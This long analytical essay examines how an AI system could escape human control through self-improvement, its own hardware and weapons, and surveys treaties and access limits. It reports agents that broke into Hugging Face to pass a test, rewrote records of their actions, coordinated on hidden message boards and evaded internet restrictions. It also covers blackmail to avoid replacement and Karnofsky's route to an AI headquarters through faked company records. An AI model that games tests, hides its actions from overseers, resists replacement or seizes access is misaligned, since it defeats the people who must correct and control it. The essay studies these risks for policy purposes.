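In the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, the agents were trying to get a result that people had asked for, but ignored the conditions on how to get it. This is a form of misalignment. The Hugging Face agents, for example, tried to get a passing score rather than solve the task as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the intrusion a failure of alignment as much as of security.

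If a system had a lasting aim of its own, that aim would show up as behaviour that the task can't explain. The best candidate is that some Hugging Face agents were willing to sacrifice their own results for the group, which an agent that aimed only at its own score would not do. But the group was also trying to pass the test, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Their willingness to sacrifice results therefore looks like a useful habit applied in the wrong place.

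Such habits can persist even if the aims do not. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the system earlier agents had used to leave one another messages, erasing its contents. By 8 July, new agents with no access to those messages had built another message board. Nothing suggests that the old agents passed a plan to the new ones. The same training and obstacles were enough to produce the behaviour again. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced it back to May.

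The agents' attempts at concealment also fit a short-term aim. They tried to change the record of their actions but did not try to change their written reasoning, where they discussed the cheating openly. A system with a secret aim would presumably start by hiding its reasoning, or would never write the aim down, so the records can't rule out a secret aim. AISI drew a similar conclusion about its own incident, describing the deception as a by-product of the agent's persistence with its task.

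Anthropic's blackmail scenario comes closest to showing self-preservation, because some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even without any conflict over goals. However, the researchers wrote the threat into the story and left the model few other ways to respond. The study therefore shows that some models will act to avoid replacement when a situation invites it, but not that they look for such situations.

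One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A commenter on the post offered a simpler reading, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so.

The simpler reading, that the agents were pursuing a test score, is probably right about the motive, but it isn't much comfort. The agents sought more access, more helpers and less scrutiny because these are instrumental goals, which help with almost any task, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. They may have stopped short of anything worse because their task lasted only a few days, and access beyond that would not have helped. Developers are working hard to lengthen the tasks that agents can do. An agent with a year-long task would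 behave much like one with a lasting aim, because staying in operation and keeping its access would be useful for most of that year.

An agent that controls weapons could also kill the wrong people without having a lasting aim, if it treated a rule about targets the way these agents treated the rules of a test. How often that would happen is unknown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which the big developers' agents escaped from a test environment, faked a result or otherwise did something their users hadn't wanted. The count shows that the July attack wasn't an isolated event, but it can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without a violation. It also doesn't explain why the violations happened. To find out, METR wants outside investigators to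 be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

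## What changes when one system has all three powers?

Nobody has built an AI system with all three powers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's agents showed early signs of some of these abilities in July, when they broke into Hugging Face and experimented with faking their own records.

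People could stop a dangerous system by outwitting it, cutting off its supplies or attacking it. The system is harder to outwit if it can improve itself, harder to cut off from supplies if it can make its own hardware, and harder to attack if it has weapons.

### How the powers feed one another

Suppose an AI system is good at research. It finds better training methods, and its successors design faster chips and cheaper robots. The chips run more copies of the system, which do more research. The robots build and repair factories and power stations, so workers can no longer stop the system by going on strike. If the system also controls drones and missiles, anyone who wants to cut its power lines has to fight it first, and it uses some of its research to improve those weapons.

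In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe the first two steps of this sequence. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once AI does a large share of the world's research, they expect a century's worth of new technology in less than a decade, followed by explosive industrial growth. The dangers they list include drone swarms.

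"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. New weapons would arrive faster, but people would still need as much time to think, argue and sleep.

The whole loop can't run faster than its slowest part for long. Chip factories take years to build, so a system might spend a long time improving its software while people still supplied everything else. The table below assumes a misaligned system that plans ahead. Real systems would have each power to some degree, so many would fall between the rows.

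| Powers | What the system gains | What still holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | More ability, perhaps including hacking and persuasion | People supply its chips and electricity and have all the weapons |
| Own hardware | Chips, robots and repairs without human workers | People may outwit it or seize its factories |
| Weapons | The means to kill and threaten at once | Fuel, ammunition and repairs run out, and it can't learn faster than its opponents |
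| Self-improvement and hardware | Better software and more chips to run it on | Armies can destroy its factories |
| Self-improvement and weapons | Better tactics, and a way to deter people from interrupting its research | A long war would destroy the power supply it needs |
| Hardware and weapons | Factories that it can defend, and replacements for the weapons it loses | People may find weaknesses that it can't fix |
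| All three | The means to improve, supply and defend itself | Perhaps only rival AI systems or physical limits |

A rough calculation shows why the combination matters. Suppose each of the three ways of stopping a system works four times out of five, independently of the others, and each power defeats exactly one of them. A system with none of the powers survives all three attempts with probability $0.2^3$, or one in 125. With one power the probability is one in 25, with two it is one in five, and with all three the system always survives. The last power a system gains therefore raises its chance of survival far more than the first, whatever the order.

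The powers overlap. A system that made itself much more persuasive might talk workers out of a strike, so self-improvement alone could weaken more than one of the defences.

### What it would take to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI system could kill every human being, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

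Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Even if an AI system launched every one, some people would probably survive. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought several pathogens together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the system would have to find a way to reach them too.

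The researchers concluded that carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI system would have to organise production without international monitors noticing.

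According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND's researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but couldn't rule out extinction through disease. They called the greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, but thought it unclear how AI would help bring it about. They also warned that someone might combine methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

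For any of these routes to work, they concluded, an AI system would need four things:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The second condition covers access to weapons, but also civilian factories, which a system could control without any army's permission. A system that could make and repair its own hardware would meet the fourth. RAND didn't include self-improvement, presumably because it asked what a system would need, not how it would get there. But self-improvement is one way a system could become persuasive enough to meet the third condition.

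None of the three powers would give a system the goal of wiping out humanity, but robots that could run its power stations would remove one strong reason for it to keep people alive.

For now, the fourth condition probably offers the most protection. RAND's researchers expected that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down after enough people had died. A system without robots to replace its maintainers would stop working before it could find and kill the survivors.

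The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a conqueror doesn't have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI system that took control like this could kill the rest later, by any method and over any length of time.

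The comparison makes conquest look too easy. It leaves out the soldiers who had already died in the invasion. The German army also then occupied the country, while Dutch officials and police kept doing their jobs, and an AI system would need people or machines to do that work too. But the group is right that loss of control requires much less than extinction does. As one commenter on the article points out, RAND deliberately chose the narrower question of extinction, so its findings are of little use in judging whether an AI system could rule people without killing them.

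### Which power is likely to come first

The three powers probably won't arrive together. Nobody has yet built an AI system that can design better successors without help, or one that can run a chip factory without people. Giving an AI system access to weapons only takes a decision, and according to press reports, Claude has already helped to plan strikes. So a system could control weapons long before it could improve itself unaided or build its own hardware.

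Even people who expect very fast progress think factories will take longer. AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* acknowledges that there are more barriers where AI needs new robots and refitted factories, and names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the users that matter most. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, a step that *AI 2027* had placed in late 2026.

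A system that controlled weapons but had neither of the other powers could still do terrible damage. RAND researchers thought human extinction from nuclear weapons was implausible, but they described three ways in which AI could cause the weapons to be used. A government could put AI into the chain of decisions, which would require no new AI abilities, or an AI system could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or break into the launch systems.

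A system that controlled weapons but couldn't build hardware or improve its own software would find it hard to keep fighting. If it lost 5% of its drones each week to breakdowns and combat, it would have about half of them after 14 weeks and 7% after a year. Factories that replaced the lost drones would let it fight on indefinitely, and any larger output would let its forces grow. It would also struggle to adapt. If people found a radio signal that confused its drones, it couldn't change its software to resist the signal, which would work again the next day.

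This order is somewhat reassuring, because a weak system that misused its weapons would probably fail in public, and people could then take weapons away from stronger ones. But an army that connects its drones to a modest model one year may install a better model the next and keep the same drones, communication links and permissions. Each change would look like an upgrade, yet years later a very capable system might control weapons that nobody would have given it as the army's first model. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms change substantially, but the old model's good record might reassure reviewers even though it is poor evidence about the new one.

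If self-improvement came first and moved quickly, the order of the other two powers would matter less. AI Futures Project said in 2025 that it expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems capable enough to prove most estimates of AI's limits wrong. Such a system might gain control of weapons by hacking or persuasion, even if no military had given it access.

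### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people and without having bodies or weapons at the start. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* sets aside the question of why they would try. He starts from estimates in a report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training the first such system takes about $10^{30}$ calculations, and running one copy takes about $10^{14}$ a second. The computers that trained it could therefore run it for

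$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years},$$

or run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

The result depends on the ratio between the two amounts of computing, which is uncertain. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies, still far more than the number of soldiers in any army.

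People could respond by switching off the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would look for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place with servers and factories that is safe from shutdown. The copies might use threats or promises of money to recruit people to buy the property in their own names. Or they might fake the records of the company running them, so that they seemed to be doing its work. From the headquarters, they could build robots and weapons until people hesitated to attack.

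In his argument, the system gains the three powers over time. Its copies research how to run more copies on the same hardware, then build factories and weapons. He also thinks people would probably give AI systems robots and weapons anyway, because it would be profitable. He thinks limiting human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers could be more dangerous in many ways, because a single escaped system would find plenty of unused hardware and few competitors.

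The copies would also have other ways to gain power. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, lists seven techniques a power-seeking AI system could use, including hacking, making money, persuading or coercing people, gaining political influence, improving itself and acquiring the power to destroy. Each technique could help with the others.

A commenter on that list made two objections that also apply to Karnofsky. If AI systems gained power slowly, many with different goals would have time to appear, and they might fight one another. And if people discovered the plot, it would become an ordinary war, which the AI side would lose today because it needs electricity and people don't, and because nearly all military equipment has some parts that people operate by hand.

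Karnofsky answers the first objection by arguing that rivalry between AI systems doesn't protect people if the systems would cooperate against them. The Hugging Face attack gives this some support, but nearly all of the agents that joined it were copies of one model. Models from rival companies might be much less likely to cooperate.

The second objection is right about the present. The headquarters Karnofsky describes would take time to build, and until it is ready the AI copies depend on staying hidden. His argument is therefore stronger against the idea that AI needs superhuman intelligence to be dangerous than against the idea that it needs its own hardware.

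### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to seize power. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and go on strike, but more because none of them can work without people. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend.

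Governments depend on people as well. They need taxes and soldiers, and soldiers come from the population that a cruel government would harm. An army can refuse orders or let protesters overthrow its rulers. If AI systems earned most of the country's income and did most of its policing and fighting, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

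Competition will probably push companies and states to replace people with AI systems. A company that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers falls behind one that automates. Businesses that profit from automation can then use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to slow automation.

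In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer influence what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses can use the same resources more profitably. Making each AI system do what its owner wants wouldn't alone prevent either outcome, because the owners are themselves under pressure to replace people.

If thousands of companies and governments gradually replaced people with AI, they would remove the same dependence on people as robot factories and automated weapons would, without any single system needing all three powers. There would be no moment of attack for people to notice, and each step might look like a sensible way to save money or lives.

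*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because an economy that stopped providing for people might also become too unstable to keep building chips. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when the state doesn't need its citizens' taxes, if they are in place before the money arrives.

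### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think the debate puts too much weight on intelligence. They focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so companies, governments and individuals have many chances to shape what happens.

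Narayanan's slides on this work, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model, and companies then build products with it, such as a code editor. Early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. Adaptation can be especially slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the costs are well known.

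Self-improvement would speed up the first stage but couldn't remove obstacles outside the system. A model that redesigned itself overnight would still need someone to connect it to a missile battery or let it run a factory. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

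They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but they think these will take a long time even if abilities keep growing quickly. Whether new models are impressive or disappointing is therefore not evidence for or against their view. They argue separately that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

They describe their view as both a prediction and a recommendation. Many limits on AI's power are outside the system, and they think those limits should stay there. An army that gave a general AI model control of its drones would be ignoring this advice, but that wouldn't show that their account of how AI gains power is wrong.

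### The facts in dispute

One factual disagreement is over who sets the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. They think safety is a major reason. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

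AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. Armed forces seem to be eager in some areas and careful in others. They quickly adopted Claude for planning, but most of the AI inside weapons is still narrow. If planning software matters more than the AI inside weapons, the faster estimate is the better guide.

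The two sides also disagree about whether a capable system can get past the limits people put on it. The July incidents give each side some support, since OpenAI's agents got out of their test but a volunteer kept another agent's malicious code out of an open-source project. Both cases involved only software. An AI system can't end a shortage of electrical transformers by arguing or hacking, although it might persuade people to build more.

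Researchers also disagree about how much practice AI needs in the physical world, which affects how soon factories could run without people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand trials only after earlier ones had proved safe. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving doesn't inherently require so much data, and better AI should need less. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Future robots might start with similar knowledge from video and simulation, but nobody yet knows how well it would carry over to factory work.

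Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to change what institutions want, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on institutions to decide what AI may do. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on weapons is an example of this competitive pressure, though courts and Congress can still restrain the department.

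## Which limits exist or are proposed, and how far do they reach?

Governments have been negotiating over AI-controlled weapons for years. The limits on self-improvement are mostly promises that AI developers have made about their own conduct, and hardly any rules cover AI systems that build their own hardware.

### What the experts agreed about autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The general laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them, as the Turkish outlet A News explains. Governments disagree about whether weapons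 that choose their own targets need extra rules.

On 5 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements that rules on autonomous weapons could contain. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is not binding but could lead to treaty negotiations.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under this text depends on what it can do, not on what its makers designed it for. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a weapon counts if it finds its own targets within a category, such as any tank of a certain model, but not if the people planning the attack have chosen a particular group of targets, such as a specific formation. The American directive on autonomous weapons makes much the same distinction.

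According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text also affirms that obeying the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cutting references to design and development, ethics, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the text's scope from all international law to the law of war.

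Several of these cuts matter for misalignment. A model acquires a faulty aim in training, so rules that cover only its use can't prevent it. If an attack went wrong, investigators would need a traceable record to tell whether the cause was the model, an enemy's trick or an officer's order. Because the law of war applies only in armed conflict, the text doesn't cover police drones in peacetime. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had wanted to keep the requirements for predictability and traceability because they implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

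States also interpret the requirement for human control differently. The draft included oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that a person could judge whether an attack was lawful, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep this provision. Türkiye accepted the final wording but stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant direct control. In Türkiye's view, a weapon may act by itself within limits that a person authorised beforehand. Under this reading, a soldier might meet the requirement by launching a drone at noon and authorising it to attack any military truck on a certain road until six.

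The text mostly does not cover AI that suggests targets to people. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites the outlet's September report that the American and Russian delegations had removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. Critics cited in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* complain that the text leaves out software like that used by Israel's army to select targets in Gaza. The American directive arguably has the same gap.

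### Two more years of talks

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand. The conference never carried out its regular review of the convention.

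A round of U.N. talks on AI weapons ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Russia still opposed a treaty. Diplomats told *The Guardian*, according to RBC-Ukraine, that its delegation deliberately dragged out the talks.

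The same diplomats said that the United States wanted a statement everyone could accept, though it opposes a binding treaty. In a working paper of 4 November, it proposed five more years of work on non-binding rules, which governments could adopt and update faster as technology changes. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, which follows a *Newsweek* report, gives another US argument, that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians compared with weapons that lack them. This is plausible for a missile that homes in on a tank instead of landing somewhere near it, but it has little bearing on general AI agents, whose failures are less predictable.

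Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that supported a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

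These numbers partly measure how much a government had to commit to. News reports put France and Germany on opposite sides. The German foreign ministry, quoted by HeadTopics, said it would join negotiations on a binding protocol if everyone could accept one, but might also support something weaker.

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly. Its working paper for the September talks, ICRC (2026), would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military "by nature". A tank meets that test, but a farmhouse becomes a target only if fighters use it, and a machine is much more likely to misjudge how people are using a house than to misidentify a tank. The rule would limit what a misaligned system could attack only if the weapon's designers built the limit into it.

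### Nuclear launch and the bills in Congress

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and it doesn't bind later presidents. It didn't define human control or provide for inspections. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American delegation in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons at this year's Asia-Pacific summit. That suggests both governments still take the subject seriously, but it isn't a new commitment.

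A defence bill that the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put a similar limit into American law. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It wouldn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

For other weapons, the committee's bill would keep the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add requirements that testers could check. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The military would have to keep records of how each system selected its targets and a database of failures and near misses. These rules would help with misalignment by giving investigators evidence, even without agreement on what counts as human judgment.

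The bill assigns much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate's framework would pass Congress. The committee also encouraged the military to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so even the stricter bill would be accompanied by wider deployment.

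### Promises about self-improvement

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This limit also covers an AI system building new systems of similar or greater ability.

The scientists could not bind anyone, and the limit they proposed leaves a lot of room for argument about what counts as approval. An agent that saves notes after each task improves itself a little, and its user may have approved this only by leaving a setting switched on. A head of research might approve an AI-designed successor without being able to understand the design. Both would have given approval, but neither would have much control over the result.

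Developers have set their own thresholds for automated AI research. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, quote two. Anthropic's was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. One of Google DeepMind's was a model that people had already used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google DeepMind can measure this against past progress, but would know only afterwards that a model had crossed the threshold. Stix and colleagues also point out that companies don't define these thresholds in terms of loss of control.

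Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Semafor* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and *Transformer* called this the end of voluntary pauses. A published threshold can still warn outsiders, but it isn't much of a limit without a promise to stop.

Companies paused some of their work after their agents attacked real organisations. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said that it had suspended outside tests of its models' hacking ability and some of its riskier training. After an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models.

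These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it is worried, even with competitors close behind. But OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a successor to the company's flagship model, so the interruption doesn't seem to have delayed stronger models for long.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The evaluators would help most with overseeing self-improvement, because outsiders now rely mainly on a company's own account of how much research its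 AI does.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they can publish it. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

Stix and colleagues note that a 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats loss of control as a risk that developers must assess and reduce. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding law. Neither the California law nor the EU rules forbid a company from letting a model train its successor, and the AI Act exempts systems used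 only for military purposes.

### Machines that build machines

None of these measures was written for factories that run without people. The Beijing red line covers AI systems that copy themselves, but not robots that make motors for other robots. US export controls limit who may buy advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, so a fully automated chip factory in Arizona wouldn't violate those controls.

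Safety laws don't fill the gap either. Inspectors can check that a robot arm stops when somebody steps in front of it, and planning officials can refuse permission for a new building. But each factory could pass every inspection while the whole network of mines, power stations and factories gradually stopped needing people.

There is little pressure for a rule, because no such network exists. A rule would be easier to write before companies build their businesses around automation. A government could, for example, require people to keep control of the electricity supply to automated chip factories and of software updates for their robots. Companies would give up some savings, but people could still stop production. Stix and colleagues already say that AI needs extra restrictions in power grids and other critical infrastructure, and this rule would extend that idea to factories.

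### Limiting access without proving alignment

Stix and colleagues start from the problem that nobody knows exactly which abilities or tendencies would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or how much of each it would need. They therefore recommend limiting three things that people can control now:

- the deployment context, meaning what people use the system for and where;
- its affordances, meaning the tools and resources through which it can affect the world;
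- its permissions, meaning what it may do with those tools.

In the earlier example, an officer tells a planning agent to stop rocket fire from a district. Stix and colleagues would first look at how the army uses the agent. They regard an AI system that only transcribes old military documents as much less dangerous than one that helps the military choose targets. The officer's agent would count as high-stakes. The staff running it would have to work out how an error could spread, for example if one faulty briefing reached every unit in the area or caused an enemy's automated defences to respond.

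They would then ask whether the agent needs each tool to do its job. One sensible answer might look like this:

| Tool | Does the agent need it? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reports | Yes | Read them, but not edit or delete them |
| Reconnaissance drone | Yes | Request flights over the district by an unarmed drone |
| Messages | Yes | Send drafts to one named officer |
| Memory | Partly | Keep facts about this mission, which staff later delete |
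| Writing its own tools | No | Nothing |
| Internet | No | Nothing |
| Connection to weapons | No | Nothing |

These restrictions would make the behaviour seen in the hacking tests much harder. The agent couldn't recruit other agents, create fake accounts or rewrite the record of its work. Deleting its memory would also reduce the drift that occurs when agents learn from their own notes.

The restrictions wouldn't stop the agent from misleading the officer. If it didn't mention that a launch site was beside a school, the officer might approve the attack. So the officer would need the original images, and another analyst would have to check some sites without seeing the agent's ranking. Checking 40 sites a day for ten minutes each would take an analyst less than seven hours.

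Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems may persuade people to give them more access. GPT-6 Astra treated an automatic reply as permission to attack, so an agent's request for a new tool should go to somebody outside its conversation who can see why the army withheld the tool. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing the restrictions regularly and whenever the risks change. Under that advice, an army would have to review all the restrictions when it installed a better model, even if the drones and the software around the model stayed the same.

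There are a few uses that they think no safeguard can justify, and their example is direct AI control of nuclear weapons.

Stix and colleagues don't expect limits on access to be enough forever. Restrictions make systems less useful, so companies and armies will want to loosen them. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They think loss of control will then happen on most of the paths they consider, because even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction.

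That conclusion depends on whether the danger falls over time. With a constant 1% yearly chance of disaster, the chance of at least one in a century is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If safeguards halved the yearly risk every year, the total chance would stay below 2% over any length of time. Stix and colleagues are right that nobody can guarantee safety in advance, but they don't show that people would fail to reduce the risk.

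### What inspectors could check

Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody can take a similar measurement of a neural network and learn whom it will attack. A drone that needs a person's approval to attack when it is inspected could also lose that restriction in a software update the next day.

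States are also unlikely to share their software. Türkiye put on record that the September text must not require anyone to share source code or training data.

But inspectors could check some things without understanding the model. They could see whether a planning computer had a physical connection to a missile battery, how far a drone could fly and whether it carried a warhead. Records of target selection, like those in the Senate bill, could provide evidence after an attack, although a government could falsify them. Limits on access are therefore easier to verify than limits on aims, which is another reason to start with them.

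Outsiders could only partly verify a pause in training. Large data centres use so much electricity that outsiders could probably notice if one shut down. If it kept running, they couldn't easily tell whether its chips were training a successor or answering customers' questions, though evaluators inside the company could.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for binding arms control on AI, partly because the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. In the meantime, governments could use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. For example, they could tell one another how they test autonomous weapons. Even in nuclear arms control, the field with the most experience of verification, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

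### Rivals who don't comply

A treaty may not bind the states that people worry about most. CIGI quotes a Russian diplomat who told the United Nations in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". China, Israel, Russia and the United States also refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI in February 2026.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate through the General Assembly, where one state can't block the majority. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines also began outside the consensus system. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. For decades the ban changed what many armies did, but it was weakest among governments that most expected a war.

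Some limits are worth keeping even if an enemy ignores them. An army gains nothing from a planning agent that can contact strangers on the internet, and a government that lets software launch its nuclear weapons endangers itself. Limits that slow an attack are different, because an army that waits for human approval may lose drones to one that doesn't. That is a good reason to seek mutual agreement on them.

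### What delay costs

Safeguards can lead to deaths in war. A rocket launcher may drive away a few minutes after firing, so ten minutes of checking could let its crew attack again. Ships need defences that react faster than sailors can. Both examples support exceptions for particular situations, such as the American directive's exception for defence against incoming missiles, but not giving a general planning agent control of long-range weapons.

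Slowing AI development could also delay medical treatments. About 60 million people die each year. If faster AI would let medicine prevent 1% of those deaths, a pause that delayed this by three months would result in about 150,000 more deaths. If the pause also reduced by one in 50,000 the chance of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people, it would prevent about as many deaths in expectation.

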